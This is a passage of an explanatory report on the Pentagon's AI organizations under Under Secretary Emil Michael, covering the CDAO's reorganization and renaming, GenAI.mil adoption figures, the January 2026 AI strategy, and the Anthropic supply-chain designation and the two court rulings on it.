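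Hegseth could still change anything the law did not specify. He removed the Strategic Capabilities Office director's status as a principal staff assistant, one of the senior officials who advise the Secretary directly, but the DIU's director kept that status. He also decided to make both organizations field activities, which provide a service to several parts of the military, because he thought this would protect their small size and speed. The change required a certification to Congress, which he told Michael to prepare. The Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced its new status on 14 January, when Michael was still its acting director.

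Hegseth's memo gives the CDAO no comparable protection. When Hicks created the office, she cited a 2018 law, since amended, as the basis for having it report to the deputy secretary. Feinberg nevertheless moved it by memo, and a later deputy secretary could presumably take it back by memo too. In December 2025, the Congressional Research Service said Congress could choose to fix the CDAO's reporting line, as it had for the DIU.

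Breaking Defense doubted that the DIU's legal protection would matter much. Ash Carter had created the Strategic Capabilities Office as deputy secretary and the DIU as Secretary, and their reporting lines were left over from his personal interest in the two offices. The outlet reasoned that a director who tried to bypass Michael would get little sympathy from Hegseth or Feinberg.

### Did the move demote AI?

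People began arguing over the move as soon as Feinberg's memo leaked. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had led Project Maven and then the JAIC, said the military would see moving the AI office away from the department's top two officials as a sign that AI was not a priority, whatever Feinberg intended. He would have found the move more reasonable if the military were further along in using AI. He also noted that Feinberg had not mentioned the CDAO's links with the combatant commands, which run military operations around the world and had been testing the office's software.

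Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, called demoting AI "pretty risky". He said the outcome would depend on how far the services had already adopted AI, since only those doing so on their own could manage without a powerful central office. A third former official, whom Breaking Defense did not name, thought AI should become an ordinary part of the department's business, but found a research organization an odd place for an office whose job was rapid deployment.

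The department argued that research and deployment belonged together. A defense official said the move would add no layers of review and would create an "innovation engine" running from the laboratory to the battlefield. The CDAO (2025) said the realignment would speed up AI adoption across the department. The Congressional Research Service, however, called the move "an effective demotion" in rank.

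The Service was right about rank, since the CDAO had reported to the Pentagon's second-ranking official and now reported to an under secretary. But much of what has happened since counts against Shanahan's larger claim that AI would lose priority. The CDAO gained responsibility for Maven, a way to enforce its requests for data, and the leading role in the new AI strategy's seven projects. Feinberg also continued to issue orders himself about the office's most important program.

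The CDAO also kept its links with the combatant commands. It listed Swarm Forge among its results for 2026, a project with Special Operations Command that took new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in 90 days. It had also started work with Indo-Pacific Command on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), including agents for targeting. Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting second-in-command, said that unifying the innovation offices under the chief technology officer had allowed it "to move much more quickly", according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Mapes worked for Michael and was unlikely to criticize the change publicly, so the projects are better evidence than his statement.

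Maven and Swarm Forge do not settle Horowitz's question, however, because a central office pushed them forward with the support of Hegseth and Feinberg. If anything, they suggest that the services still needed such an office, and that it could be effective a level lower as long as the people at the top took an interest. That interest could fade under another Secretary, and the CDAO would then have to compete with hypersonics and the under secretary's other priorities for attention.

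The CDAO had lost many senior leaders and technical employees by August 2025, but DefenseScoop reported those losses in its story on the memo, so most of them came before the move and are weak evidence of its effects. GAO had already found that the office had not properly defined and identified the department's AI workforce, and the Pentagon's inspector general was reviewing it. These troubles may help explain why Feinberg reorganized the CDAO. In January Hegseth named Cameron Stanley, a former head of Project Maven, to run it, with a new team that included people from Palantir, Meta and Amazon's cloud business.

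The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could ask GAO to study how different reporting lines affect the fielding of AI. Later that December, Congress gave the under secretary, who now supervised the CDAO, the power to direct the services on research, but this did not mean that it approved or disapproved of the office's move.

By January 2026 Shanahan had a different complaint. He told Breaking Defense that he liked the logic of aligning the innovation offices but expected friction, because Hegseth had blurred the boundaries between the chief technology officer and the organizations under him. He asked where a company with a good idea was now supposed to go. Hegseth's memo partly answers this. Companies with a product to offer go to the DIU, and those that want to hear what problems the military needs solved go to another office under Michael, the Mission Engineering and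 Integration Activity. It is unclear whether companies find this easier to navigate than the previous arrangement.

### Drones move toward the Secretary

Breaking Defense's prediction about the DIU has not held up well. Owen West, a former Marine and assistant secretary of defense, took over from Michael as director in the spring of 2026 and cut the unit's seven technology portfolios to three, centered on drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs" (networks that link sensors to weapons). At the start of October he took leave to run the new office for unmanned systems, and his deputy, the former venture capitalist Travis Metz, became the DIU's acting director. *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'* (Vincent, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Metz reports directly to Hegseth, as does West in his new job.

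One of those sources said the DIU was "in the same place" as before. This is legally correct because the January memo had preserved the director's access to the Secretary. Michael ran the unit for the first months after August 2025. He no longer does, though he presumably still supervises its budget and plans, and its acting head can take disagreements directly to Hegseth.

The unmanned-systems office was never under Michael. The department created it on 1 July 2026 to bring the development and purchase of drones and other autonomous systems under one manager, who reported to the deputy secretary, according to Seapower's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). By October the manager, West, reported to Hegseth instead. This moved responsibility for the Pentagon's drones up a level, the opposite of what had happened to its AI office.

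The new office is meant to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. The command would have "service-like authorities" and a four-star officer in charge, and is intended to speed the adoption of robotic weapons across the military. Hegseth wants it to both buy and use drones, so that operators and engineers can adapt a design as the fighting changes. It needs legislation, and the target date is 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Until then, West is planning the command through Project Agincourt with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

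Hegseth assigned the drones to West that day and gave Michael Project Meridian, a study of future wars and the technologies the United States will need for them. Its co-directors are Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey of the weapons company Anduril, and Newt Gingrich, the former Speaker of the House. If Congress approves the command, much of the military's autonomous equipment could pass through an organization that the under secretary does not supervise. Michael would still have a say before development of certain autonomous weapons began, unless the overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 removes that role.

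### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents and job titles. The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), Stanley called the new name "a clear signal" of the department's direction, but existing programs, solicitations and partnerships were to continue without interruption. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but the Pentagon's office works on the same AI as before.

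The website redesign mattered more in practice, because it left out most of the office's leaders. An earlier CDAO page named at least nine, including the directors of Maven and the War Data Platform and the deputies for warfare, intelligence and policy. By late November the new site showed only Stanley and Mapes. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said that Colonel Molly Solsbury was no longer Maven's program director and that several other senior jobs were vacant. Eight months earlier, Feinberg had promised that making Maven, which helps commanders choose targets, a formal program would create "clear lines of accountability", but Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running it.

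In October, Trump also made Michael one of four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body with no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Despite its confusingly similar name, it is separate from Stanley's office.

Stanley's office most likely still reports to Michael. Hegseth's January memo placed it under him, Mapes described the same arrangement in May, and the department did not announce a new supervisor when it announced the office's new name in November. But the Pentagon did not provide the office's current structure when Vincent asked for it.

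## What has Emil Michael done with AI, and who has resisted?

Emil Michael cut the Pentagon's list of priority technologies to six and oversaw the spread of commercial chatbots to more than half its workforce. His main opponent has been Anthropic, which would not let the military use its Claude models for two purposes. The department responded by labeling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and two federal courts have since ruled in opposite ways on whether it could do so.

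### From 14 areas to six

Michael replaced Heidi Shyu's 14 critical technology areas in November 2025.

| Area | What Michael wants from it |
|---|---|
| Applied artificial intelligence | Faster decisions by commanders; AI that works at the front when communications fail |
| Biomanufacturing | New materials made with biotechnology; safer supply chains |
| Contested logistics | Self-driving deliveries, predicted repairs, and spare parts made where troops need them |
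| Quantum and battlefield information dominance | Navigation without GPS; communications that survive jamming |
| Scaled directed energy | Lasers and microwaves that shoot down drones and cruise missiles cheaply |
| Scaled hypersonics | Very fast missiles, and defenses against them |

AI is first on the list because the list is alphabetical. Michael told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the previous 14 areas had "made true prioritization impossible", spread money too thinly and confused industry. He said he chose the six current areas for their near-term effect on the battlefield, after consulting the military services, intelligence agencies and companies. Each area has its own senior official, who is accountable for it and runs "technology sprints" that are supposed to produce something usable in months.

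The cut dropped some entries and regrouped others. Microelectronics, space technology and renewable energy lost their own entries, while AI and autonomy also appear under logistics. Shyu's "trusted AI and autonomy" became "applied" AI, which shifted the emphasis from proving that a system works to using it.

### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth signed the AI strategy on 9 January 2026. He wanted an "AI-first" military and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. He told his staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

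The strategy, as the Department of War (2026) issued it, has seven pace-setting projects:

- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up the simulations in which the military tests its methods against opponents who also have AI.
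- **Open Arsenal** aims to turn technical intelligence about enemy equipment into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** is meant to make deterrence more active, with "dynamic pressure" in place of fixed deployments; Hegseth did not explain how.
- **GenAI.mil** gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models.
- **Enterprise Agents** works out how to build AI agents for office work quickly and securely.

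Each project has a single leader, who must show progress to Michael and Feinberg every month. Each service, command and agency also had to name at least three projects to follow soon after, which the CDAO ranks by speed and impact.

The intended users of the seven projects were due to give their first demonstrations by 9 July. Swarm Forge already had work to show in May, when the CDAO was describing its 90-day drone project with Special Operations Command. GenAI.mil has the longest public record, though it consists mostly of user counts.

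The Barrier Removal Board, the team in Michael's office that can waive non-statutory rules, meets monthly. The obstacles Hegseth wanted cleared included rules on testing, certification, contracting and security approval. In the public text, he did not say whether the board could waive the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, which are not statutory.

The strategy makes three demands of companies. The CDAO must be able to deploy a vendor's newest model within 30 days of its public release. Models must be free of "ideological 'tuning'", judged by benchmarks that the CDAO had 90 days to write. Within 180 days, every contract for AI services had to permit "any lawful use". Hegseth assigned the writing of that clause to the acquisition under secretary, but Michael negotiated it with Anthropic.

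### Counting users on GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, on a network for sensitive but unclassified work. Two months later, the Department of War reported a million unique users in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By May, Michael was reporting 1.4 million users and 65 million prompts. The department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), when the platform had 1.7 million users, according to Fortune (2026). In September, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, reported more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

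These numbers measure different things. A unique user may have logged in only once. In June Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. That is hard to believe, because his own May figures come to about 46 prompts per user over five months, or roughly two a week. If 1.5 million people had typed one prompt a day, they would have passed 65 million prompts in about six weeks. He probably gave the total number of people who had ever used AI as the number who used it daily.

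Stanley's weekly count is better evidence of regular use, and would mean that about two thirds of the workforce used the site that week. It is also higher than the platform's all-time total from about three weeks earlier. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could explain the jump, but so could a change in how the department counts users.

Some of the use comes from pressure on employees. Posters in the Pentagon at the launch said they were highly encouraged to try the new tool, and DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) found that their first reactions were mixed. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that staff could not bring in any product they had not run through AI at least once. The official reasonably wanted them to learn the skill, but such an order raises usage counts whether or not the product improves.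 Hale (2026) described another noncombat use in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*.

Another official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer what took four hours on government systems. This person could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect the tool to an inbox. Yet the Department of War has said that staff deployed hundreds of thousands of agents there in the first six months. Access may have varied, or the department may count very simple tools as agents.

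Usage counts show that people have access and that many find some reason to log in. To show military value, the department would have to compare the same task done with and without AI, and measure both quality and time. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure "mission impact" alongside usage, and he wants future funding to depend mainly on the two together. Usage is much easier to count, so there is a risk that funding will be based mostly on it.

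Michael's best example of GenAI.mil's value is an operations order written by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. He testified that a corps order normally runs to more than 2,000 pages and takes a team of technical writers six to nine months. With GenAI.mil, he said, nine writers wrote a complete one in six weeks, for an exercise set in U.S. Southern Command's area, Latin America and the Caribbean.

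The claim rests on Michael's word. He did not give the size of the usual team, so the labor saved is unknown. He also did not say how much text the writers reused from older orders, or how many mistakes officers found in the new one. His nine-month baseline is probably the paperwork for a large exercise, because the corps keeps troops ready to deploy at short notice and could hardly take that long to write orders in a real crisis. Cutting that time by three quarters or more would be a real saving and would let the corps train more often. It is weak evidence for Michael's broader point, that AI helps commanders make better decisions in war.

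### Models for secret networks

Around the start of May, the department announced agreements with eight American companies to put AI on its Secret and Top Secret networks. They were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. Anthropic was not among them, although the military already relied on Claude for classified work. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command had used Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury.

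Michael later said the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on one model, whoever made it. He said that the leading company changes every month or even every week, and that troops would suffer if their only supplier fell behind. This is a good argument for having several vendors, but not for banning one of them.

### What Anthropic and Michael disagreed about

In July 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Their dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Michael and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued about these bans by email from 4 December to 4 March and traded drafts of a contract. The U.S. District Court for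 the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) draws on those emails in its account of the dispute.

On weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. His objection to surveillance went further, because he thought AI enabled kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address". He accepted that the department, not a company, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

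Michael held that a vendor may not restrict the military "beyond what is in the law". He also complained that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to make that call in the middle of an operation. He was also troubled that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the department acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

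The disagreement is over whether limiting AI to lawful uses is enough of a safeguard. If existing law and policy already forbid the worst uses, a vendor's limits add little except doubt about who is in charge. But much of what governs autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite itself. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had fallen behind, so a promise to stay within it does not address his concern.

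### The supply-chain designation

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February.

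The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Michael wrote the justification afterward, in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during combat, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He cited the company's contract terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said he thought they were "very close".

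The email and the memo can be reconciled if the danger lay in Anthropic's terms, because better terms would have removed it. That would mean the security threat was a contract dispute, which one more draft might have settled, rather than a fear of sabotage.

### Two courts

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

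Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. The law at issue, section 3252 of title 10, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that the government's entire rationale was Michael's memo, which the evidence did not support. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She set the designation aside and barred agencies from carrying out the wider bans, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

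The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. That designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He accepted that Anthropic meant well. Although the company has no "kill switch", he reasoned that it shapes Claude whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever.

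| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An adversary, through sabotage or subversion | Anyone who manipulates a product, whatever the motive |
| Why officials acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

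The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of her narrower statute, so the rulings conflict less over what the laws mean than over why Hegseth and Michael acted. The weak point in the majority's reasoning is that every AI company shapes its models by training them. The department also tests each new version of Claude before using it, and Lin found no explanation of why those tests would miss a problem. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought "manipulate" required deceit, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

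Anthropic had broad support. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes supporting briefs from 149 former judges, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. After Lin's ruling, Thayer argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by keeping control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a sound reason to cancel a contract, and Anthropic had offered to help with the cancellation. It does not by itself justify forbidding a company that sells to the Pentagon from buying Claude for unrelated work.

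On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The surviving label remains in force until the court acts.

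### Replacing Claude

The department's chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days, by early September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. He offered no test results, and he had strong reasons to present the change as a success.

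Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. Lin noted reports that the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, had begun using the company's new model, Mythos, in the spring. The government did not explain to her why it would use a model from a supplier it considered an intolerable risk.

### Michael's views on the AI companies

Michael wants AI companies to restrict some uses of their models. In June 2026 he said the companies had a responsibility to protect their models against exploitation, and that he was concerned about people turning them into weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). This is compatible with his case against Anthropic if his concern is who uses the models. He expects a company to keep criminals and foreign spies from misusing its models, but not to second-guess the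 American military.

In September, Michael's organization resisted calls to slow AI development. Stanley, not Michael, said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

In an October interview for The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, Michael threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government. Such controls could cut a company off from foreign customers, who are a larger market than the Pentagon for most AI companies. As under secretary, Michael cannot impose them himself, because the Commerce Department administers most controls on commercial technology, but he could press for them at the White House through his seat on the Super Intelligence Force.
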